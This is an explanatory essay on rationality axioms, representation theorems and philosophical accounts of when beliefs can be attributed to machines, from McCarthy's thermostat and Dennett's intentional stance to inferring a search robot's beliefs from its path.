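# Rationality axioms and the attribution of belief to AI systems

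## Rationality axioms and the attribution of belief

Rationality axioms are formal conditions on an agent's preferences, on its degrees of belief, or on how those beliefs change with new evidence. Economists, philosophers and mathematicians developed them during the twentieth century to characterise rational choice. They also bear on when a machine's behaviour justifies attributing beliefs, knowledge or desires to it. According to a family of theorems, any agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if it had particular beliefs and desires. These theorems seem to offer a test for belief that requires only a record of choices.

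The test is harder than it looks because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choice. For example, a delivery robot might take the longer of two corridors from a hospital pharmacy to a ward because it believes a trolley is blocking the short one. Or it might have no such belief and prefer the long corridor because its designers penalised it for passing busy doorways. An observer who assumes what the robot wants can treat the choice as evidence of what it believes, and vice versa, but the choice alone doesn't establish either.

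### Preference, utility and credence

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, makes the example precise. An agent's preference relation is its ranking of options, where A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B for the agent. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A (A ≻ B), and if both hold, it is indifferent (A ~ B). A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent those preferences. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

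Suppose the short corridor takes 2 minutes when it is clear and 12 when the robot has to turn back, while the long one always takes 5. Let utility be minus the number of minutes, and let the robot's credence in a blockage be 0.5. The short corridor then has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−12) = −7, and the long one has −5, so the robot goes the long way. If the credence is instead 0.1, the short corridor's expected utility rises to −3, but if the robot also gives the long corridor a bonus of 4 for its quiet doorways, the long corridor's rises to −1, and the robot still goes the long way. Even an observer who knew that the robot cared only about time could infer from this choice only that its credence in a blockage was at least 0.3.

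### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

All this assumes that an agent's preferences have enough structure to carry numbers. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which they do. Their conditions concern preferences over lotteries, options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. Write {pA, (1−p)B} for the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The four axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets them out (with the ranking symbol turned the other way), are:

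1. Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The robot can rank a late delivery against a scratched wall.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. If it ranks the lift above the ramp and the ramp above the stairs, it ranks the lift above the stairs.
3. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p, {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. Some gamble between a punctual delivery and a lost parcel is exactly as good as a late delivery.
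4. Independence: if A ≽ B, then for any C and any p, {pA, (1−p)C} ≽ {pB, (1−p)C}. If it prefers the lift to the ramp, it still does when a coin toss might cancel the trip either way.

All of these axioms can be disputed. Completeness depends on what a preference is. If it is just a disposition to choose, every agent satisfies the axiom automatically, since it always ends up doing something. That is the natural reading for a machine observed from outside, but then satisfying completeness shows little about the machine. If a preference is a judgement about which option is better, an agent may simply lack one. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with cyclic preferences is open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that leaves it worse off for certain. An objection to continuity is that many people think no chance of death is small enough to accept for $10,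 but, as the encyclopedia entry points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries some risk of death.

Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone draws one ticket out of a hundred, and the lotteries pay as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
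| L2 | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, but no utility function u can reproduce both preferences. Once the shared 66 tickets cancel out, preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34 u($2400) to exceed 0.01 u($0) + 0.33 u($2500), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the opposite.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone comparing holidays who likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is 3/4 if Amsterdam's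 is set at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, and 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

### From choices to beliefs

Lotteries come with their probabilities attached, so this theorem yields desires and no beliefs. Corridors do not come with stated odds. To describe the robot as having a view about the trolley, an observer needs credences, and the standard requirement is that they obey the probability axioms. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, gives them for a finite set of possibilities:

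1. The whole set of possibilities gets credence 1. The robot is certain that the corridor is either blocked or clear.
2. No proposition gets a credence below 0. Its credence in a flood may be zero, but not −0.1.
3. Credences in incompatible propositions add up. If a trolley gets 0.2 and an empty corridor 0.7, then "a trolley or nothing" gets 0.9.

A representation theorem shows that if an agent's choices meet certain axioms, the agent can be described as pursuing some objective, such as maximising expected utility. (Some also prove the converse.) *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) describes the typical theorem as showing that if an agent's preferences obey constraints C, then a unique probability function and a unique utility function represent the agent's preferences as maximising expected utility. (Strictly, the utility function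 is unique only up to the choice of zero point and unit.) Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, the most famous of this form, derives both functions from preferences among options whose outcomes depend on uncertain facts.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if the agent can be described as maximising expected utility. A violation therefore shows that no such description fits the options as the observer has described them. The other direction matters more for attribution. If an agent's choices satisfy the axioms, the observer can conclude that it acts as if it had certain beliefs and desires. The "as if" is necessary because the theorem's premises concern only a ranking of options, so the proof applies equally to a person, a robot or a sufficiently large table of canned responses.

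### Interpretationism

Concluding that a system has beliefs because it acts as if it does requires a philosophical premise. The usual candidate is interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if supposing that it is rational and has them explains or predicts its behaviour well. In Dennett's version, set out in *True Believers* (1981), a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, a strategy known as the intentional stance.

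Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use three criteria for whether behavior is "well explained". The explanation should make accurate predictions; it should have power, meaning that it makes them across a wide range of independently specifiable circumstances; and it should be tractable, meaning that the predictions are easy to derive. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is tractable but has no power, because we can't independently specify when an apple wants to fall. By contrast, attributing a desire for coffee to a person lets us predict that they will stop wanting coffee after several cups and may well want it again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but deriving these predictions from it would be too difficult for it to be useful here.

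With that premise in hand, the argument from axioms to belief runs like this:

1. The system's choices satisfy the axioms.
2. By a representation theorem, there are credences and utilities on which the system acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
3. A system whose behaviour such a description explains well has the beliefs and desires in the description.
4. So an observer may attribute those beliefs to the system.

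Step 2 gives step 3 less support than it seems to. A representation theorem takes a complete preference ranking and returns a credence function and a utility function that fit it. Power, in Lederman and Mahowald's sense, means predicting new cases correctly. An observer who needs all of the robot's choices to work out its credences has only summarized those choices, without predicting any. The attribution starts to explain the robot's behavior when credences derived from some choices also predict others, for instance when the 0.5 credence that accounts for the detour also predicts how long the robot will wait at a closed door.

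### Existence, uniqueness and truth

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether any attribution of belief fits a system's behaviour, whether only one does, and whether an attribution that fits is true or merely useful.

Representation theorems mainly show that a representation exists if a system's preferences meet the axioms. Whether a given system meets them has to be tested by experiment. For example, *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found higher compliance in models that generate reasoning before they answer. Such tests are necessarily incomplete, because the axioms cover every option and every probability, and an experimenter can try only some.

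Uniqueness is a harder problem. Savage's theorem yields a single probability function, but only under strong assumptions about the range of options the agent can rank. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, the same preference ordering can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable. Elliott thinks the problem is more serious still, and builds on an argument by David Lewis. Take three possible worlds that differ in nothing the agent could ever sense or do; for the robot, they might differ only in the contents of a sealed room. One attribution gives them credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9. Another gives them credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5. In both, the three worlds have a total credence of 0.6 and a credence-weighted average value of 7. The two attributions therefore predict the same behaviour after any evidence,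 although the third world is the most likely of the three on the first attribution and has credence 0 on the second.

Savage's theorem doesn't exclude this, Elliott argues, because it needs a different input from the one Lewis's observer has. The theorem starts from a full ranking, including how the agent would choose between any two options if they were the only ones, whereas Lewis's observer knows how the agent would behave given different evidence. To find out how the robot ranks its third and fourth choices of corridor, someone would have to close the first two, but the robot's sensors would then register the closures, which may change the credences under investigation. Lewis's remedy was to add a constraint that favours, among the attributions that fit, the one whose beliefs and desires would be reasonable for an agent with that history. If the robot's camera has just recorded a trolley,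 the constraint supports attributing the blockage belief. That seems sensible, but the standard of reasonableness comes from outside the axioms.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that being able to represent something in a certain way doesn't make the representation true. A bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes taking a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem would still assign him his old beliefs, which he no longer has. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise objects that these theorems don't show that the probabilities they construct are the agent's actual degrees of belief.

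An interpretationist has a decent reply to the bank machine case. "Human teller" is a poor explanation by the test of power, since it predicts that the machine will go home at night and leave the building in a fire. Holmes is the harder case, and the two sides disagree about whether it is possible. If having a belief is nothing more than fitting a pattern of behaviour, then Holmes's beliefs must match the whole of what he is disposed to do. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this objection and reply that it assumes something extra about how belief relates to preference, which no representation theorem establishes. They are right, because interpretationism is that extra assumption and needs its own defence.

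Some writers set the dispute aside. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to language models. He defines quasi-belief the way interpretationists define belief, but stipulates this as the meaning of a new term rather than offering it as a theory of belief. Congdon (2025) discusses the definition in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach in experimental work. It judges attributions of belief purely by how well they predict, and grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

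### Norms and conditions for interpretation

The axioms also play two roles in these arguments. They are norms for how an agent's preferences and credences ought to be, so a violation is a fault in the agent. They are also conditions for interpretation, part of what it takes for an observer to find beliefs and desires in the agent's behaviour at all.

Suppose the robot picks the lift over the ramp, the ramp over the stairs, and the stairs over the lift. If transitivity is a norm, the robot has bad preferences, which an engineer should repair. If transitivity is a condition for interpretation, the observer has not yet found a utility function, and might look for one by redescribing the options. Perhaps the robot treats "the stairs when the lift was free" and "the stairs when the ramp was free" as different outcomes. According to the encyclopedia entry, the danger is that with enough redescription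 any preferences count as rational, and the theory no longer works as a standard that an agent could fail. Some philosophers respond by limiting which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about. Others accept the consequence and use expected utility theory to organise descriptions of what an agent believes and wants.

A strict interpretive reading is hard to maintain because people violate the axioms. Those who choose L2 and L3 in Allais's lotteries break the independence axiom, yet nobody concludes that they have no beliefs, so full compliance cannot be necessary for belief. Dennett starts from perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances dictate, which fits the way people interpret each other, but this procedure has no fixed stopping point. How many violations are too many for an attribution to be worth making depends on how much behaviour it still predicts,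 and on whether a simpler account of the mechanism predicts more.

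## When a thermostat can be said to believe something

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. He admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat. There is always a simpler explanation: a strip of metal bends, a circuit closes and the heating comes on. He chose the example because such a simple device makes it clear what attributing a belief involves, and partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy to talk about machines this way.

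For McCarthy, attributing a mental quality to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Attribution is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, like thermostats, and most useful for those whose structure we mostly don't know. McCarthy attributes mental qualities one at a time, so a machine can have beliefs without love, a sense of humour or beliefs about its own beliefs. He declines to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities".

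### Beliefs for a program we can read

Suppose we have a program's complete listing and could work out its behaviour by simulating it. McCarthy gives six reasons for attributing beliefs to it anyway:

1. We usually can't observe the program's current state directly, and a few beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what we do know about it.
2. A simulation might run a billion times too slowly, or need facts about the environment that nobody has. Predicting from beliefs may not need a computer at all.
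3. Beliefs may support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.
4. Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. A programmer can diagnose a false belief first and then look for the code that produced it.
6. The difference between two programs may be easiest to express as a difference in what they believe.

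His example is a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If it refuses to run a user's program, it may believe that the user has just had a turn or has used up their quota. A maintainer can test these guesses with surprisingly little knowledge of the code.

McCarthy acknowledges that all six reasons come from limits on what observers can find out. They explain why people would want to attribute beliefs to programs, but not what makes one attribution better than another. He proposes two kinds of definition to explain that.

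### Definition relative to an approximate theory

Some concepts have a definite meaning only inside a simplified theory. Suppose a detailed theory T describes the world by a state s, and a simpler theory T′ describes it by a state s′. Wherever T′ applies, some s′ corresponds to s, and certain quantities agree, so that f(s) = f′(s′). But T′ may contain other quantities that have no counterpart in T.

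McCarthy's main examples involve counterfactuals. He wants to call an output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To check this, we have to change the intentions and hold everything else fixed. Take a theory in which u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. If x, y and z are all 1, then within the theory u would be 5 if x were 2. In the world, changing x might also change y, and u might then have a different value. The counterfactual has a definite answer because the theory treats x, y and z as separate components.

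McCarthy thinks ordinary counterfactuals are often true or false within a theory. For example, two ski instructors may disagree about whether a pupil fell because he didn't bend his knees or because he had his weight on the wrong ski. A film can settle the argument because they share a theory of skiing. Similarly, "if the thermostat had believed the room was too hot, it would have turned the heat off" is true in a theory of the thermostat's beliefs and goals. The theory doesn't specify whether someone warmed the air or bent the metal strip with a finger.

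### Judging a whole set of beliefs

The second tool is a way to judge attributions of belief. Let B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. An engineer who knows how a particular machine works can write down such a predicate for it, but McCarthy thinks it impossible to write one formula that defines belief for every machine in every world. He therefore uses a predicate about predicates, β(W, M, B), which means that B, taken as a whole, is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. "Good" here means that B attributes the beliefs we would expect M to have, whether or not those beliefs are true. The sentences are in the observer's language, and the machine need not contain them in any form.

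For the thermostat, suppose the setting is 70°F. It turns the heat on at 69, turns it off at 71, and leaves it alone in between. McCarthy's simplest B gives it three possible beliefs ("the room is too cold", "the room is too hot", "the room is OK") and the goal that the room should be OK. His seven criteria for a good B apply as follows:

| Criterion | What a good B should do | The thermostat |
|---|---|---|
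| Consequences | Include sufficiently obvious consequences of the machine's other beliefs | It does no reasoning |
| Change | Have beliefs change reasonably and not too fast, through inference, communication or observation | Its beliefs come from observing the temperature |
| Consistency | Keep the beliefs as consistent as possible | It has one belief at a time, so it can't contradict itself |
| Rational action | Have the machine do what it believes will achieve its goals | It heats when too cold and stops when too hot |
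| Communication | Count the machine's assertions among its beliefs, unless it has a goal that involves lying | It sends commands but makes no assertions |
| Introspection | Sometimes include beliefs about its own beliefs or ignorance | It has none |
| Economy | Use as few beliefs as will account for behaviour and internal changes, and preferably cover a family of machines | Three suffice, and it has no opinion on who won the battle of Waterloo |

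The thermostat meets the criteria, but partly because several of them require nothing of it. McCarthy calls the benefit of ascribing beliefs to it modest. He finds more benefit under the last criterion, because the same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways. The economy criterion also rules out ascribing beliefs to stones, because a stone has no behaviour for beliefs to explain.

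He reports one practical use of attributing beliefs to thermostats, from his own house. When the upstairs was too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Both hypotheses were worth checking, but both were wrong. A plumber found that a controller had tried to shut off the hot water and a valve had stuck.

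β doesn't guarantee that a good B exists or that only one does. McCarthy compares the problem to solving a cryptogram, where two different solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short. He expects the same of belief in systems of practical interest, which is more optimistic than Elliott's argument about rival credences would allow. A thermostat, though, is a very short text. McCarthy describes a second B on which it has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he isn't sure which B is better. His rule for such cases is that a machine believes p only if every reasonably good B includes p. "The room is too cold" survives, since it follows obviously from "it is 66" and "it should be 70", but the beliefs about exact temperatures do not.

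### The intentional stance

McCarthy noted that Daniel Dennett had given very similar reasons for attributing mental qualities to machines. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone trying to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the player would trace the flow of energy through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part does its job. The best chess programs were already too complex for this, even for their designers. The remaining option is to assume that the design is also a good one, work out the most rational move given the machine's goals and information, and expect that move. This is the intentional stance, which Dennett later set out in steps:

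1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett's working rule is to attribute to a system the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. We therefore attribute to a thermostat a belief about the room but none about the weather. We attribute a false belief only when something in the system's history explains the error, such as a lamp placed too close to the sensor. We then predict that the thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room has reached the desired temperature.

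The intentional stance assumes a lot of rationality. In 1971 Dennett took rationality to mean optimal design relative to a set of goals and constraints, and he counted logic as part of it. If a system could believe some propositions without believing what follows from them, an observer couldn't rule out that it would do something "utterly stupid", and so couldn't predict anything. When a prediction fails, the observer first revises the information or goals attributed to the system, and doubts its rationality only later.

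McCarthy thought this approach attributed too much to chess programs. Their beliefs almost always concerned particular positions, and no program of the time could represent a general claim such as "Black has a backward pawn that White can put pressure on". He thought this limitation explained many of their weaknesses. He also distinguished using a law of logic from believing it, since a program may constantly apply a rule of inference that it has no means of representing.

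### The knowledge level

Engineers describe a computer at several levels, including electrical circuits, logic gates and programs that manipulate symbols. In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, proposed another level directly above the program. At this level, an agent consists of goals, knowledge and a body that can perform certain actions. Its behaviour follows one law, the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer can attribute to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle. Dennett's stances are an observer's ways of describing a system, but Newell made the stronger claim that the knowledge level really exists in the machine. He considered this a scientific hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong.

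Under the principle, an agent selects every action that leads to its goal as a candidate, not just the best one, and if it has two goals, it prefers actions that serve both. This often leaves more than one candidate. Newell's example is the story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows that one door hides a tiger and the other a beautiful rival, and signals to her lover which to open. Her knowledge and goals don't determine which door she indicates.

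Newell knew that a utility function could fill such gaps, but thought that using one meant giving up the original aim. A utility function assumes preferences that already settle every choice, so it no longer explains those choices by what the agent knows about its surroundings.

Newell assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, although nobody does. He defends the assumption by saying that the knowledge level is an approximation. It can reliably predict that people will find the way to their own bedrooms, but not whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. Predicting that kind of memory requires the program level.

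McCarthy therefore assumes the least rationality. He asks only for behaviour that is "somewhat rational", as one criterion among seven. Newell assumes unlimited inference but no optimal choice, while Dennett starts from both and relaxes them as needed. None of the three requires the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which would be hard even to test on a device that never chooses between lotteries. (Researchers later built on McCarthy and Newell in a formal model that infers a robot's beliefs from its path.)

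### Does this make belief too cheap?

McCarthy's claim was the philosopher John Searle's favourite exaggeration on behalf of the computer. In a passage from *Minds, Brains, and Science* that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy replied that it had three: the room is too hot, the room is too cold, and the room is just right.

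Searle tells this as a joke, but it contains an objection. If a thermostat has beliefs, learning that some new machine has them tells us almost nothing about that machine. McCarthy's own definition of legitimacy strengthens the objection. If Anna believes the room is too cold, she may put on a jumper, shut the window or complain, and she will disagree with anyone who calls it warm, whereas the thermostat will only close a switch. Saying that the thermostat believes the room is too cold therefore expresses only a small part of what the same words express about Anna.

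McCarthy replies by limiting what he attributes. He writes that the thermostat doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the internal structure of the sentence in which we state its belief is part of our language and not the thermostat's. He also doesn't attribute beliefs to every machine, since cars are more complex than thermostats and yet it is hard to find beliefs for them. In his *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983), he planned to elaborate the thermostat until it became hard to describe without mental terms. Dennett replied in 1971 that the label doesn't matter, because calling the beliefs "belief-analogues" leaves the predictions unchanged. He could no longer give that reply by 1981, when he held that any system the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense.

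Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests attributing beliefs when doing so unifies facts that the mechanism leaves separate. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single physiological explanation covers just those cases, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does. A single thermostat fails this test because one mechanism explains everything it does. The class of all thermostats comes closer, since they share no mechanism, but "each switches the heat to keep the room near its setting" unifies their behaviour just as well without mentioning belief. Searle's complaint seems right about a single thermostat, but it is weaker for systems with more varied behaviour.

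### Belief without rationality

Another objection is that people attribute beliefs to systems they don't regard as rational. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) argues that attributing mental states and attributing rationality are independent, though he takes no position on whether everyday interpretation assumes rationality.

Suppose an observer thinks that a robotic vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes that its battery is low and its docking station is in the kitchen. The observer can't predict the robot's movements from these states without a rule connecting the two. Dennett's rule is that the robot does the most rational thing. The observer could consistently assume instead that it does the least rational thing, or could adopt a regularity such as "if the robot wants to recharge and believes the docking station is in room X, it turns towards room X".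 This regularity happens to produce sensible behaviour, but the observer can use it without the idea of rationality. The observer can also predict inferences without assuming rationality. If a robot fallaciously concludes "today is Friday" from "it is laundry day" and "if today is Friday, it is laundry day", an observer who knows that it reasons this way can predict its next belief.

In rational analysis, a method developed by the psychologist John Anderson, a researcher derives a system's optimal behaviour from its goal, environment and computational limits. A thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room within a temperature range, and do so optimally, without the researcher attributing any desire to it.

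Datteri mainly criticizes research on how people see robots. In one widely used questionnaire, people look at 34 scenes with a humanoid robot called iCub and judge, for example, whether it "was trying to cheat" at cards or "was unbalanced for a moment". Their answers may show whether they choose mental descriptions, but not whether they expect the robot to act rationally. Gergely and colleagues came closer to testing for an expectation of rationality in an experiment with 12-month-old infants. They showed the infants a ball curving around an obstacle and then removed the obstacle. The infants were more surprised when the ball still curved than when it went straight, although they had seen only the curved path before.

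Datteri is right that an observer can attribute beliefs to a system without attributing rationality to it, but this doesn't settle whether behaviour could ever support a belief attribution without some assumption of rationality. If the vacuum cleaner drives away from the kitchen, perhaps it wants to recharge and acts irrationally, or perhaps it is rational and doesn't want to recharge. Datteri mentions that it may also believe there is a more powerful docking station in the opposite direction. If the observer can choose the rule that links beliefs and desires to action, as well as the beliefs and desires themselves, even more attributions fit the same behaviour.

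An assumption of rationality fixes the rule that links a thermostat's beliefs and goals to its actions, but knowledge of its mechanism can too. McCarthy's criteria allow this because they cover internal states as well as behaviour. If a thermostat is wired backwards, it heats the room when the room is already hot. An observer who sees only this behaviour and assumes the thermostat is rational would conclude that it wants the room hotter or mistakes hot for cold. An electrician who finds an accurate thermometer and two swapped wires can say that the thermostat knows the room is too hot and turns the heat on anyway. Similarly, if a thermostat's wires to the furnace were cut, McCarthy would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone fix it.

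## Inferring a robot's beliefs from the path it takes

McCarthy left observers to judge for themselves whether a set of beliefs suited a machine. In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling*, the computer scientists Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz (1994) tried to make that judgement precise enough for a program to carry out. They asked what links a machine's beliefs to its program and physical parts, and when an observer can treat it as having beliefs at all. They answered the first question from the machine's behaviour. An observer who knows what a robot wants, and how it chooses when it is uncertain, can watch where it goes and work out which beliefs would make that route the best one.

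### A robot looking for a can

The example that Brafman and Tennenholtz use in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* is a robot that has to find a small can at one of three positions, A, B or C. It can move in any direction and recognises the can from 2 metres away. The model has these parts:

- The robot's local state, l, is the information it holds: its position reading, and whether it has seen the can.
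- A possible world is a complete situation, including the robot's local state and the can's actual position. PW(l) is the set of possible worlds in which the local state is l. At the start it contains three worlds, one for each position of the can.
- A protocol assigns an action to every local state. (Their later papers call this a policy.)
- A belief assignment gives each local state l a nonempty subset of PW(l), called B(l). These are the worlds the robot treats as plausible. Below, {A, B} means the worlds in which the can is at A or at B.
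- The perceived outcome of a protocol is the list of utilities it would produce, one for each plausible world.
- A decision criterion is a rule for choosing between such lists. Maximin picks the list whose worst entry is highest, and the principle of indifference picks the one with the highest average.

The agency hypothesis holds that in every local state the agent follows a protocol whose perceived outcome is the best available by its decision criterion. Brafman and Tennenholtz justify it by pointing out that people build machines for a purpose, so a machine acts as its designer's agent.

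They choose a simple utility function for the robot, 10 − x + 20, or 30 − x, where x is the length of its path to the can in metres. If the robot believes {A, B}, it may follow a protocol that visits A first and then, if necessary, B. A is about 11 metres from the start and B is about 4 metres from A, so the path is 11 or 15 metres long and the perceived outcome is (19, 15). This outcome has no entry for C because the robot ignores how well the protocol would do if the can were there.

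### From the path to the belief

Suppose an observer sees the robot set off to the left of centre, between A and B. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, treat the observer's task as a constraint satisfaction problem. The observer must find beliefs that, together with the known utility function and decision criterion, make the observed behaviour optimal.

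The distances above fit a layout in which A, B and C lie in a row, 4 metres apart, and the robot starts directly opposite B, 10 metres away. The midpoint between A and B is 10.2 metres from the start and 2 metres from each position, so the robot can see the can from there whether it is at A or B. The whole trip is 12.2 metres long and yields 17.8 in both worlds. Under maximin this beats visiting A first, which might yield only 15. (The robot can do slightly better by checking one position from a little further back, but its path still runs between A and B.) The belief {A, B} therefore explains the path.

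Other beliefs explain the path less well. If the robot believed {A}, it would drive straight to A and get 19.2. If it believed {B, C}, it would head to the right, between B and C. Brafman and Tennenholtz also exclude {A, B, C}, on the grounds that a path up the middle would then be better.

This last exclusion doesn't hold in the layout just described. A robot that goes up the middle until it can see B, then checks A, and ends at C travels about 16.6 metres in the worst case. Going first to the midpoint between A and B and then to C reduces the worst case to 16.2 metres. A maximin robot that thought all three positions plausible would therefore also set off to one side, and the observer could distinguish {A, B} from {A, B, C} only by a small difference in angle. When several beliefs fit the behaviour, Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm returns the most general one, which leaves the most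 worlds plausible. Here that would be {A, B, C}, unless the angle ruled it out.

Inferring beliefs this way assumes that the observer knows what the robot wants. *A preference-based interpretation of other agents' actions* (Lang, 2004) shows that otherwise opposite beliefs can explain the same actions. For example, an agent in a room with a red lamp and a green one might check the green lamp, find it on, and then flip the red lamp's switch. It may have believed the red lamp was on and wanted only the green one lit, or believed the red lamp was off and wanted both lit.

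Lang also varies how rational the observer assumes the agent to be. In one example, an agent on a map of nine places makes a single move. It has three possible destinations if it always takes a shortest route, and six if it merely avoids useless steps. The stricter assumption lets the observer infer more but fails sooner, because after one more odd move no destination is consistent with it.

### Knowledge without rationality

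The same model also defines knowledge, without using utilities or decision criteria. The robot knows a fact if the fact holds in every world in PW(l), the set of worlds that its local state doesn't rule out. If its position reading is always accurate, it knows where it is. It doesn't know where the can is until it has seen the can or eliminated the other positions. Once its local state records that A and B are empty, the robot knows the can is at C, even if it then drives away.

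This definition came from work on robots and computer networks in the 1980s. In *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) analysed knowledge as a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment. He contrasted this with the usual view in AI, that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from sentences it stores. In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) pointed out that knowledge in Rosenschein's sense can satisfy the axioms of S5, a standard logic of knowledge, even in a machine that stores no formulas. One of those axioms is that whatever an agent knows is true.

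Network engineers were already reasoning this way informally. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives the example of a computer that sends a packet of data and receives an acknowledgement. An engineer will say that the sender now "knows" the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. This is true if an acknowledgement never comes back without a delivery, whether or not the sender has goals.

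The definition depends on which worlds the observer counts as possible. If someone might have put the can at a fourth position, D, then a robot that has found A and B empty no longer knows that the can is at C.

Unlike knowledge, a belief can be false. A robot that believes the can is at A or B is mistaken if the can is at C. Also unlike knowledge, belief can't be inferred from the relation between the robot and its surroundings, because PW(l) contains all three positions whatever the robot believes. An observer can infer which worlds the robot ignores only from its choices, and only if the observer already knows the robot's utility function and decision criterion.

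### How the beliefs change

To predict the robot's next move, the observer also needs to know how its beliefs respond to new information. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose a rule they call admissibility. Take the worlds the robot considered plausible, move them forward by the action it has just taken, and keep those that are consistent with its new local state l′. In symbols, if N(B(l)) is the set of plausible worlds after the action, then

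B(l′) = N(B(l)) ∩ PW(l′), provided this set isn't empty.

If it is empty, the evidence has contradicted everything the robot believed. The new local state is then a revision state, where its beliefs can be any nonempty subset of PW(l′). (The AGM postulates, a well-known set of axioms, concern how an agent ought to revise its beliefs, whereas Brafman and Tennenholtz ask how an observer should describe the changes.)

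Suppose the robot believes {A, B} and sees the can at B. Its beliefs shrink to {B}, and the observer correctly predicts a right turn. This is arguably weak evidence that the robot believed {A, B}, since any robot that wants a can will turn towards one it has seen. A better test is whether the robot keeps to its course between A and B before it has seen anything. If it finds both positions empty, it is in a revision state, and {C} is the only belief left.

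Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, for an agent that remembers all its earlier local states, a belief assignment is admissible if and only if some ranking of the initial worlds generates it. At every point, the agent treats the highest-ranked worlds it can't yet rule out as plausible. For this robot, A and B tie for first place and C comes second. If there were a fourth position, D, the ranking would also determine whether the robot looked at C or D after finding A and B empty, but it might be impossible to tell which from its path up to then.

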